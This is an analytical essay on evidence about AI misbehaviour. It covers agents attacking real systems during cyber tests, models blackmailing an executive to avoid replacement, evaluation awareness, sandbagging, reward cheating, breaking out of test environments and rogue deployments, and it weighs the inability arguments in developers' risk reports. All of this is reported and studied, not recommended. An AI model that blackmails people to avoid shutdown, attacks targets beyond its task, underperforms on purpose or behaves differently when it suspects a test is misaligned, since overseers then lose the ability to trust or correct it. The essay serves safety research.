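The rate of harmful runs also depends on which runs you count. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model could have reached the internet during a security test. It found six harmful runs, or about one in 23,500. A wider search of 481 million transcripts of many kinds brought the total to seven, or about one in 69 million. But when Anthropic built simulated exercises with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs.

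None of these figures measures the risk in ordinary use. The two searches include vast numbers of runs in which the model had no reason or opportunity to attack anyone, and they may have missed some cases. The simulations have the opposite problem, because another AI was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The models also took severely harmful actions only when they said the people or systems involved weren't real. That was true in the simulations, and models that suspect a test may behave differently elsewhere.

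AISI's figure of 10 runs in 122, or about 8%, is better evidence of a rate because the number of attempts is known. But it covers only agents that had hacking tasks, internet access and weakened safeguards. It is also an average over seven models. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions, so the rate was probably higher than 8% for that model and lower for most of the others.

The outcome of a single run can mislead. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes Anthropic's warning in July that its incidents were "not part of a controlled, experimental comparison". Anthropic had noticed that only in the most recent incident did a model do what it most wanted, which was to recognise a real target and stop without prompting. That may not be a sign of progress, because when Anthropic replayed the research model's run from that point, the model backed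 off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each further ten actions gave it another independent 5.5% chance, it would take about 120 actions to have an even chance of stopping, but it might have carried on indefinitely if its decisions were strongly linked.

Comparisons between models under the same conditions are more informative than the incidents themselves. In the simulated exercises, Claude Opus 4.6 took severely harmful actions in 21% of runs, far fewer than the newer and more capable Mythos 5. Mythos 5's successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 33%. In simulated tasks outside cybersecurity, such as ordinary software engineering, Mythos 5 tried to get past the limits of its test environment in 59% of runs, while Mythos 5.1 never did. Anthropic cautions against relying on the exact ranking, but the gap between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 is large enough to suggest that poor judgement isn't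 an unavoidable result of greater skill. Mythos 5 also did worse than Opus 4.6, which suggests that greater skill doesn't automatically improve judgement.

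## Does good behaviour also depend on wording?

Small changes can make an agent misbehave as well as reason badly. In tests, a new cover story has roughly halved a model's rate of bad behaviour, and models that hardly ever started an attack often continued one already under way. Most of these changes altered the situation, so there is much less evidence about the effect of paraphrasing alone.

The argument from brittleness considers only the failure of harmful plans, which usually ends the danger. Safe habits, such as asking before deleting a file, can fail too, and those failures may create danger. Lapses add up like mistakes in a long plan, so an agent that keeps to a safe habit on 99% of occasions has only a 37% chance of no lapses in 100 occasions.

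A change of wording can affect both how often an agent attempts something harmful and how often it succeeds. Suppose an agent attempts harm at 2% of its opportunities and succeeds in 40% of those attempts, so 0.8% of opportunities end in harm. A new wording confuses the agent, which halves its success rate to 20%, but the wording also triples its attempts to 6% of opportunities. Now 1.2% of opportunities end in harm, 50% more than before.

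### The blackmail scenario

The best-known test of restraint is *Agentic Misalignment*, which Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic published in June 2025. In its main scenario, an AI email assistant at a fictional company learns that an executive plans to replace it and is having an affair. Many of the 16 models tested threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive dropped the plan.

In one version, the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether the situation was real or a test. It resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it said it was being tested. Tests may make the model look safer than it is, but this comparison doesn't establish how much the belief itself changed its behaviour, because the researchers didn't assign runs to the two groups at random. Whatever made the model suspicious in some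 runs may also have made it more careful.

*Simple Role Assignment is Extraordinarily Effective for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 resorted to blackmail in 65% of runs when researchers made the secret an affair and 36% when they made it bribery. Giving the model the role of a "principal" reduced the rate to 11% in the affair scenario, and combining the roles of principal and mother reduced it to 8% in the bribery scenario.

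The experiment covers a single older model. The most effective role differed between the two versions, so someone who had to choose a role in advance might not do as well. Exposing bribery is also morally different from exposing an affair, so changing the secret changes more than the wording.

### Did the researchers write the bad behaviour into the story?

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at AISI (2025) argue that studies like this reveal little about how often models would misbehave elsewhere. They compare research on scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a wrong aim) with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Those attempts looked very successful until the psychologist Herb Terrace studied recordings of a chimp called Nim and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs.

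They think scheming research relies too heavily on striking anecdotes and often lacks a proper comparison. One study of models that cheated at chess, for example, counted some unexpected moves as attempts to hack the game, although a model might have played badly. They also think the field has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and that it describes models as "pretending" or "willing" to do things when simpler explanations would fit.

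Summerfield and colleagues' objection to cover stories is the most relevant to wording. Suppose a model is told to recommend one dessert but is also given information that another is better, and it wavers between them. Nobody would be alarmed, but if the conflict is between finishing a task and shutting down, people take the same wavering as evidence that the model resists shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues also point out that the blackmail study's own supplementary material describes how the scenario ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure.

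A defender can reply that such studies were only meant to show that the behaviour is possible, and some are explicit about this. That is a good reply, but it leaves open how common the behaviour is. The incidents of 2026 are a stronger reply, because agents attacked real organisations although nobody had written a story to provoke them. But those agents had been given hacking tasks, some of them impossible, so the incidents don't show how agents behave in an ordinary office either.

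### Changing twelve details at once

The most systematic reply came from Summerfield's own institute, in *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026). The researchers published their hypotheses and planned analysis before running the study. They tested 23 models in 11 settings, some adapted from the blackmail study, and collected 628,653 runs. In one setting, an AI assistant ranked messages for a chief executive and could bury one that recommended discontinuing the assistant.

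They varied 12 details independently. Six were strategic, meaning that they affected whether misbehaviour would make sense as a means to an end, such as a threat to replace the AI or a conflict between its goal and people's wishes. The other six included instructions about working independently, irrelevant filler text and the name of the tag in which the model wrote its reasoning. If p is the chance of misbehaviour, they fitted

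log(p / (1 − p)) = b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂

where b is a baseline for each model and setting, and each c is the effect of one detail. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, so a detail that doubles the odds has the same c whether it raises the rate from 1% to 2% or from 33% to 50%.

The largest effects came from giving the model a goal, creating a goal conflict, telling it not to act in ways people would disapprove of, and telling it whether to act independently. When a stated goal or a goal conflict had a clear effect in a particular model and setting, the effect went in the expected direction 92% of the time. Renaming the reasoning tag had very little effect. These results are somewhat reassuring because they suggest that models' restraint responds mainly to details that ought to matter. But filler text increased misbehaviour in Anthropic's models, reduced it in Meta's and had almost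 no effect in Google's.

Strategic and non-strategic details explained roughly equal shares of the behaviour, and the strategic share didn't clearly grow in more capable models. Whether the misbehaviour would achieve anything also made little difference. A calculating agent should care about that a great deal, so the finding fits a model reacting to the most prominent parts of a story better than one carefully pursuing an aim. However, the researchers warn that the models may have missed the details about whether misbehaviour would work, which were often subtler than the threats and conflicts that could take up several paragraphs.

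Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues at first saw almost no misbehaviour in their study, so they had to adjust the settings until some appeared. This risked what they call circular analysis. Suppose a researcher includes a threat to the model, keeps rewriting the scenario until the model misbehaves, then removes the threat and sees less misbehaviour. The drop may have nothing to do with the threat. The researcher has picked a version in which several things, including chance, happened to favour misbehaviour, so almost any change would reduce it. To avoid this, the team tried out each adjustment on randomly chosen models and combinations of details.

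That makes the comparisons fairer, but it doesn't make the settings typical of ordinary use. Some of the misbehaviour was also fairly innocent. In one setting, a user told an assistant to send an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips, and failing to send it counted as misbehaviour. Recent Claude models failed to send it almost only when there was a goal conflict, and in those cases they had often stopped to ask the user for clarification. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues accept that they can't tell from results like these what, if anything, a model was trying to achieve, so that criticism still stands.

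### When the model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, makes any effect of wording harder to interpret. A changed detail may alter how the model weighs the situation, or it may just make the scenario look more or less like a test.

Suppose, using the blackmail figures, that a model resorts to blackmail 55.1% of the time when it takes the scenario for real and 6.5% of the time when it suspects a test. If one version of the story arouses suspicion in 20% of runs, the overall blackmail rate is about 45%. If a clumsier version arouses suspicion in 80% of runs, the rate drops to about 16%. Someone comparing the two versions might conclude that the new detail had made the model less willing to blackmail, when it had only made the model suspect a test more often.

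Something like this may have happened in *Propensity Inference*. Adding a threat and changing whether people would review the AI's actions had effects of similar size on how often the Claude 4.5 models mentioned being tested. The researchers had expected threats to have a much larger effect because the scenarios discussed them at length.

Counting how often a model mentions a test can miss suspicion that it doesn't put in its written reasoning. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that tools for examining a model's internals found unwritten suspicion in about 29% of the behavioural test transcripts of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic reported that suspicion had influenced a substantive choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the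 effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema complains that the company gives little or no indication of whether these choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. On this view, the important measure for safety is evaluation invariance, the extent to which a model behaves the same whether or not it suspects a test.

Summerfield and colleagues object to the term "evaluation awareness" because a model that can label a transcript as coming from a test doesn't necessarily recognise its own situation. Similarly, an image classifier that can tell indoor scenes from outdoor ones doesn't know where its computer is. This is a fair criticism of the labelling experiments they discuss, but it applies less to newer measurements, in which researchers look for suspicion during the task and connect it to what the model does next.

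A model that suspects it is being tested may also behave better or worse depending on what it thinks the test is for. It may behave better if it thinks someone is checking its conduct, but worse if it thinks the people and computers around it are simulated, because it then expects nobody to get hurt. Claude Opus 4 fits the first pattern in the blackmail scenario, while Claude Mythos 5 fits the second in the hacking tests, where it called real targets simulated and attacked them.

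### How much evidence would stop Mythos 5?

Mythos 5 targeted a real programmer in AISI's tests in July 2026. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) varied what the model knew when it was about to attack. An agent on a long task regularly replaces its full history with a summary. The researchers edited one of these summaries to add evidence that the programmer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, then let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Another AI model simulated the responses from tools and websites, so nothing reached the real internet.

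They also asked the model about the programmer. After about four edits, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. But it still attacked in every run, even after 16 edits. When they added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it did so in 3 of 25 runs. An instruction in a summary may influence the model less than one from a user, and this one contradicted other parts of the summary. Still, the model's answers changed long before its actions did.

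Not every change in behaviour is brittleness. Changing the names in a puzzle doesn't change its answer, so a good model shouldn't react, but a notice that the target is a real person should change what an agent does. Claude Opus 4.7 was right to hold back more often when a company's website displayed a notice prohibiting access, but it should have stopped altogether, so the problem here was too little sensitivity to wording.

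The same team then built 100 new scenarios, each giving the model a hacking exercise and a summary of its failed attempts. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, the main reason it gave in its reasoning for holding back, and whether it attacked in replays of the July incident.

| Model | Tried to deliver an attack | Main reason for holding back | Attacked in replays |
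|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles | yes |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | out of scope or harmful | results left out |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles | yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | out of scope or harmful | yes |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | out of scope or harmful | yes |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful | yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | out of scope or harmful | no |
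| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles | yes |

GPT-5.5 and Mythos 5.1 almost never delivered an attack in the new scenarios, but both often did in the replays, even in conditions where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. The replays began from Mythos 5's summary, with an attack already prepared. A model that wouldn't start an attack may therefore still complete a half-finished one, much as agents in Vaid's experiments copied a teammate's cheat. Agents routinely take over from one another and continue from summaries, so this could easily happen outside a test.

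GPT-5.5's attack rate was 0%, but its reasoning mostly mentioned obstacles rather than the harm, so it might have attacked if attacking had been easier.

### Why did the newer Claude models behave better?

Anthropic and AISI agree that newer Claude models attacked much less often than Mythos 5, but not on why. Each published an analysis on 23 October 2026, Anthropic's under the title *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic suggests better alignment training may have contributed, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised a test.

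AISI has good reason for doubt. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs of the 100 scenarios, while the newer Claude models considered this much more often. In the replays, models that raised this possibility generally didn't attack, and AISI thinks this partly explains Opus 5.5's clean record.

Could awareness explain the whole improvement? Suppose Mythos 5.1 never attacks when it suspects a test, and otherwise attacks at rate r. If it suspects a test in a share w of runs, then

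observed rate = (1 − w) × r

If Mythos 5.1 were as aggressive as Mythos 5 when it didn't suspect a test, r would be 60%, and it would have to suspect a test in 99.5% of runs to produce the observed rate of 0.3%. If it suspected a test in 90% of runs, r would be 3%, a twentieth of Mythos 5's rate. So unless Mythos 5.1 recognised almost every scenario as a test, awareness can't fully explain its lower rate. This supports Anthropic's view, though the calculation assumes that the runs in which the model suspected nothing were otherwise similar to the rest.

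But whatever improved in Mythos 5.1 did not carry over well to other conditions. The model often attacked in AISI's replays, and its rate of severely harmful actions in Anthropic's simulated exercises was 33%, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. Both organisations found a large improvement, but the drop was 200-fold in one set of tests and only 2.5-fold in the other, so any estimate of how much safer the new model is depends heavily on the scenarios used.

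Better tests might settle the matter. AISI has built a tool that simulates a coding agent inside an AI company, which it hopes will make its tests harder for models to recognise. Disguising tests is becoming difficult. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated, so AISI left it out of the comparison with the July incident. For the same reason, its 32% attack rate may be a poor guide to what it would do on the real internet.

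### Does skill or restraint survive changes better?

Several results suggest that skill holds up better than good behaviour when the test changes. The strongest models lose only a few percentage points when someone paraphrases a maths problem, but replacing the affair in a blackmail scenario with bribery cut GPT-4.1's blackmail rate by 29 points. In Golsefid's tests, o4-mini solved nearly all of the paraphrased problems but hardly ever objected to an impossible premise. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5, a report published with the model, rated its behaviour as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's, but in AISI's scenarios Mythos 5 attacked more than seven times as often as Opus 4.8.

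However, the comparison isn't fair, because studies of skill mostly use edits that keep the right answer the same, while studies of restraint change goals, threats and prohibitions, which we would expect to affect behaviour more. The closest thing to a meaningless change in the restraint studies was renaming the reasoning tag, which had very little effect.

Percentage points exaggerate the difference too. Researchers adjust safety scenarios until models misbehave fairly often, and the same change in odds shifts a rate most when it is near 50%. Doubling the odds of misbehaviour raises a rate of 50% to 67%, but a rate of 0.1% only to 0.2%. A wording effect that is large in a tuned scenario might therefore go unnoticed in everyday use, although at a million tasks a day, a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% would still add 1,000 cases of misbehaviour daily.

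A fair test would apply the same paraphrases to two versions of an agent task, one in which the agent only has to do the work and another in which it also has to resist a forbidden shortcut. None of these studies did this. So the evidence doesn't establish that rewording disrupts restraint more than skill, but it also gives no reason to assume that it disrupts restraint less. The argument that brittleness lowers risk works only if restraint holds up better than skill, because the unfamiliar details that are supposed to disrupt harmful plans will sometimes also lead an agent to attempt one.

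## Can tests show that a model is too unreliable to be dangerous?

Tests can show that a model is too unreliable to cause a particular kind of harm if even its best performance falls well short of what that harm requires, though the conclusion holds only for a limited time. A low average score or a poor result on altered puzzles isn't enough. In 2026, outside reviewers concluded that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But testers are running out of tasks hard enough to reveal a limit.

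### A limit on the best performance

In an inability argument, a tester argues that a model couldn't carry out a harm even if it tried. The tester picks a step the harm requires, such as getting into a protected server, and shows that the model can't do it. One success refutes the claim, but however many times the model fails, another prompt or a better tool might have worked.

Altered riddles are a poor test of whether a model is too unreliable to be dangerous, because no break-in depends on solving one. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) argued that Claude Opus 4 posed very little risk of sabotage, partly because it was unreliable on complex tasks. Its evidence included how easily people could manipulate the model, for example by hiding instructions in material it read. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) replied that this was barely any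 evidence, because a model can be easy to trick and still be good at complex work. The same is true of a model that fails altered riddles.

Averages are another problem. Suppose testers ask an agent to break into a practice server and word the request in ten ways. The agent succeeds 5% of the time with nine of the wordings and 80% of the time with the tenth. Its average is

(9 × 5% + 80%) / 10 = 12.5%

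Anyone who finds the tenth wording has an agent that usually succeeds, even though the agent appears to fail nearly always. Even someone who doesn't know which wording is best and tries each one once has an 87% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95^9 × 0.2 ≈ 0.87).

If the testers had time for only three of the ten wordings, chosen at random, they would miss the tenth 70% of the time and report a success rate of about 5%. When one wording in ten works well, testers need 29 random wordings for a 95% chance of including at least one that does. When one in 100 works well, they need 299. A few prompts may be enough to test a model that performs the same however people phrase a request, but not one whose success depends on the phrasing, so brittleness makes it harder to show that a model can't do a task.

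The average is still the right figure for some purposes, such as estimating how often the wording ordinary users choose would cause an accident.

### Drawing out the best performance

Elicitation means drawing out a model's best performance through prompts, tools and repeated attempts. Voting is one simple method. Suppose a model has to choose between two options and picks the right one 60% of the time. If its errors are independent, the majority answer from 101 attempts will be right about 98% of the time. Voting takes 101 times as much compute as asking once, though, and if the model were right only 40% of the time, the majority would be right about 2% of the time.

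Anthropic's pilot report claimed that Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks that required more than tens of minutes of autonomous work. METR pointed out that Anthropic hadn't reported results with very expensive methods, such as a vote over 1,000 samples. METR thought Opus 4 might plausibly do hour-long software tasks reliably if enough money was spent on such methods.

METR still agreed with Anthropic's claim, because the methods would be costly and impractical, and because a model that could reliably do an hour's programming would probably still be far from capable of serious sabotage. The inability argument held because better elicitation seemed unlikely to close such a large gap. An argument that depends on a model narrowly failing a test lacks this margin, since the next person to use the model may try harder than the testers did.

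### Failing on purpose

A model can also score low by deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging. A model that fails a hacking test to hide its skill may get the same score as one that fails because it misread a detail.

Anthropic and METR disagreed about whether Opus 4 would have had any reason to do this. Anthropic argued that Opus 4's unreliability greatly limited how widely the company used it and how much access it got, so a model looking for chances to commit sabotage would do better to seem capable. METR replied that a model might gain from hiding its abilities, or from misleading researchers about longer-term trends, while it waited for a later opportunity or a more powerful successor. METR's argument becomes stronger relative to Anthropic's the longer the model can wait before acting.

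Anthropic also argued that it had trained Opus 4 so hard to perform reliably that sandbagging would be difficult. METR wanted more detail, because training that concentrated on short tasks might have done little to stop the model from underperforming on long ones.

A defender of the inability argument could say that an unreliable model would also be unreliable at sandbagging. It would have to fail convincingly on every run, and a brittle model would sometimes slip and reveal its ability. If it slipped in 5% of runs, testers would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one slip in 60 independent runs. This is a fair point, but testers would have to look at the best runs, because one success in 60 hardly changes the average. The defender also has to assume that the model is bad at hiding things. METR thought that Opus 4 might in theory follow simple wrong aims "instinctually", without stating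 them in its written reasoning, though it considered this unlikely.

### What a clean record leaves open

If a model clearly has a dangerous skill, its developer can test propensity instead, by running the model many times to see whether it misuses the skill. Suppose it behaves well in all of 1,000 independent runs. If its true rate of misbehaviour is r, the chance of such a clean record is

(1 − r)^1000

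This is 5% when r is about 0.3%. The usual way to express the result is that, at 95% confidence, the rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 cases in a million uses. (It doesn't mean that there is a 95% chance that the rate is lower. It means that with any higher rate, fewer than one test in 20 would have come out clean.)

After n runs without a lapse, the upper limit on the lapse rate is roughly 3/n. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about three million such runs, which is a serious obstacle when each run takes hours and the harm could be severe.

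Rates this low have mattered in practice. Anthropic's first search after its models broke into real systems found about one harmful run in 23,500. At that rate, a test of 1,000 similar runs would have found no harmful runs 96% of the time. Testers would need about 70,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

The arithmetic also holds only if reviewers recognise every case of misbehaviour. If they recognise only half, the true rate after 1,000 apparently clean runs could be as high as about 0.6%, instead of 0.3%. Anthropic's first search relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts and missed some, including the January break-in by the early version of Opus 4.6.

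Repeated runs are not always independent either. A thousand runs might consist of 20 scenarios repeated 50 times each. If the model's behaviour depends entirely on the scenario, the testers have only 20 independent observations. If they see no misbehaviour, they can conclude only that at most about 14% of such scenarios would provoke it.

More fundamentally, the 0.3% applies only to use that resembles the test. Suppose one real task in 1,000 is impossible, and an agent does something severely harmful in 82% of impossible tasks, as Mythos 5 did in Anthropic's simulated exercises. The agent would then do something severely harmful 820 times in a million uses. Testers who gave it only solvable tasks could run it a million times without seeing this behaviour.

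It is harder to make a test resemble real use when the model can recognise that it is being tested. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi on Anthropic's August report, describes an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat for reward. On impossible coding tasks, the model cheated significantly less when the prompt presented them as a test for cheating, and it often reasoned that the test required it not to cheat. A clean record on that test would have been very weak evidence of how the model behaved elsewhere.

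### Could agents start and sustain an unauthorised operation?

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, is the most thorough attempt so far to establish the limits of what agents inside AI companies could do. Between 16 February and 16 March, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with access to the models' raw reasoning and non-public information about how the companies used them. METR wanted to know whether agents could start an unauthorised "rogue deployment" and keep it going against increasingly determined opposition.

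METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the tests, which included six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. When agents could easily check their progress, they completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They did much worse on tasks that required strategic judgement, stealth or understanding what an opponent would do.

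On motive, METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or went beyond what they were allowed to do, in order to finish the task or appear to. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agents that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. METR gave little weight to propensity benchmarks and staged demonstrations of misbehaviour, presumably because of the problems with cover stories and with models suspecting a test.

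METR concluded that agents could plausibly start a minimal rogue deployment but could not have hidden a large one from a company that was actively investigating, or kept one running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. This inability argument, which does not rely on mistakes on reworded problems, is good because the agents were weak at what a lasting rogue deployment would require.

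The conclusion is also much narrower than "agents are too unreliable to be dangerous". It doesn't rule out a small rogue deployment, which might do a lot of damage before anyone noticed. Less than four months after the study period ended, hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. That attack didn't require a deployment that could survive a determined effort to shut it down.

The companies had some influence over the process. They could withdraw without public notice until they had approved the use of their information, and they could have details removed. METR says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and that it depends on good relationships with the companies. But the agreements didn't let the companies veto the report, and METR stands by its conclusions. These arrangements justify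 some caution about what the report leaves out, but they don't justify rejecting its findings.

### Anthropic's August 2026 report

Anthropic's assessment covers the models it had on 15 July 2026, including Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model, Model 2. It examines eight ways a model with wrong aims could contribute to a catastrophe, such as undermining safety research, copying itself to outside computers or influencing decisions in a major government.

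Its first and most important claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to deliberately undermine tests and safeguards without leaving evidence. According to thezvi, Anthropic supports this with tests in which models were bad at reasoning in ways people couldn't follow, keeping things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions and misbehaving selectively.

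This claim determines how much Anthropic can learn from tests that find nothing. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden aim. If the model is bad at hiding and tests would reveal the aim 90% of the time, finding nothing would cut that chance to about 1%. If it is good at hiding and tests would reveal the aim only 20% of the time, the chance would fall only to about 8%. Anthropic accepts that if its first claim is false, many of the others fail too.

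thezvi objects that the evidence comes from evaluations, and that a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise an evaluation and do badly on purpose. There is no complete answer to this objection, because any test of hiding can fail to detect a model that hides well enough. However, the model would need to have been good at hiding from the start, without a period in which it tried and got caught. thezvi thinks the claim is probably true for now, and Anthropic lists the possibility that covert capabilities are stronger than it believes among the limitations of its report.

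Anthropic rated the risk from misaligned models "very low" in its earlier reports, and in an April 2026 update on Claude Mythos Preview it still called the risk very low, "but higher than for previous models". In August it raised the rating to "low". When it released Mythos 5.1, Anthropic explained that the change reflected greater uncertainty after the incidents in cybersecurity tests. The change therefore came from real events that Anthropic hadn't predicted, not from the models newly passing a test. thezvi is inclined to say "medium", but notes that the levels have no strict definitions, so it's hard to tell how far apart the two views are.

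Anthropic's rating covers only misaligned behaviour that could lead to catastrophe. This part of its report explicitly excludes sloppy code and honest mistakes, so an agent that deleted a customer's database because it misread an instruction would not affect the rating. The rating is therefore not evidence that unreliable agents are safe.

### What METR made of it

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher level of risk.

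These judgements are consistent. A reviewer can think that a model may well have a wrong aim and still expect no catastrophe, because the model couldn't cause one. But the low rating then depends almost entirely on the model's inability to cause one. If the next model is much more capable, Anthropic can't assume the rating still holds just because it used the same alignment training and found the same clean results.

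The review also has limits. Jurkovic and colleagues call it "relatively lightweight", and they worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the risk that AI takes over AI research and speeds it up dangerously. METR had far more access to non-public information for this second review than for the first. It again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress due to automation.

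Anthropic does have one measure of the remaining gap, an internal test called CoBench in which models try to diagnose problems that its staff have already solved. thezvi reports that Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%, while Anthropic thinks that a model able to replace its research staff completely would score about 85%. The 22-point gap is evidence that Model 2 couldn't completely replace the research staff. But the gap is not very large, given that Model 2 scored 12.5 points higher than Mythos 5 despite being only slightly more capable overall.

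### How long does the reassurance last?

An inability argument expires when models become capable enough, so its value depends on the margin. Suppose a harm requires tasks M times as long as an agent can manage, and the length that agents can manage doubles every 3.6 months, as METR recently estimated for software tasks. The margin then lasts for

3.6 × log₂(M) months

An eightfold margin would last about 11 months. If better elicitation could double the length of task the agent manages, the true margin would be fourfold and would last about seven months. These estimates are rough, because stealth and judgement may improve more slowly than programming, and an agent's ability to cause a harm may depend on something other than the length of task it can manage.

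Reviews take up much of that time. METR published its two reviews of Anthropic's report 14 and 16 weeks after 15 July, the date the assessment describes. By the time the second came out, task lengths would have roughly doubled at the current pace, and Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1. METR warned in May that it expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and it planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

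Anthropic's arguments have changed as its models have improved. In 2025, it could say that Opus 4 made clear errors on tasks longer than tens of minutes. Its February 2026 report still cited limited ability on long tasks as evidence that the risk was low. By August, its main claim was about the ability to misbehave covertly, which is much harder to measure than the ability to finish a program.

Tests of ordinary skill are also becoming too easy to find the limits of what models can do. In June, METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on its capabilities. METR concluded from the available evidence that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but said it would need more hard tasks to set a limit by testing alone. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release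 stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

Evaluators then have to rely more on other kinds of evidence. In September, METR (2026) made a preliminary assessment of Mythos 5.1's research abilities. It ran a few tests of its own over ten working days, but worked mainly from what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. Such evidence can support a reasonable judgement, but outsiders can't check it as they can check that a model failed a task.

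The reassurance from a model's unreliability might end suddenly. Anthropic lists as a limitation that both capabilities and propensities might change suddenly as models grow. thezvi shares the concern, because a model that judges its odds well may not try to misbehave until they are good enough. Until then, its developer might take the lack of failed attempts as a sign that the model still couldn't succeed.
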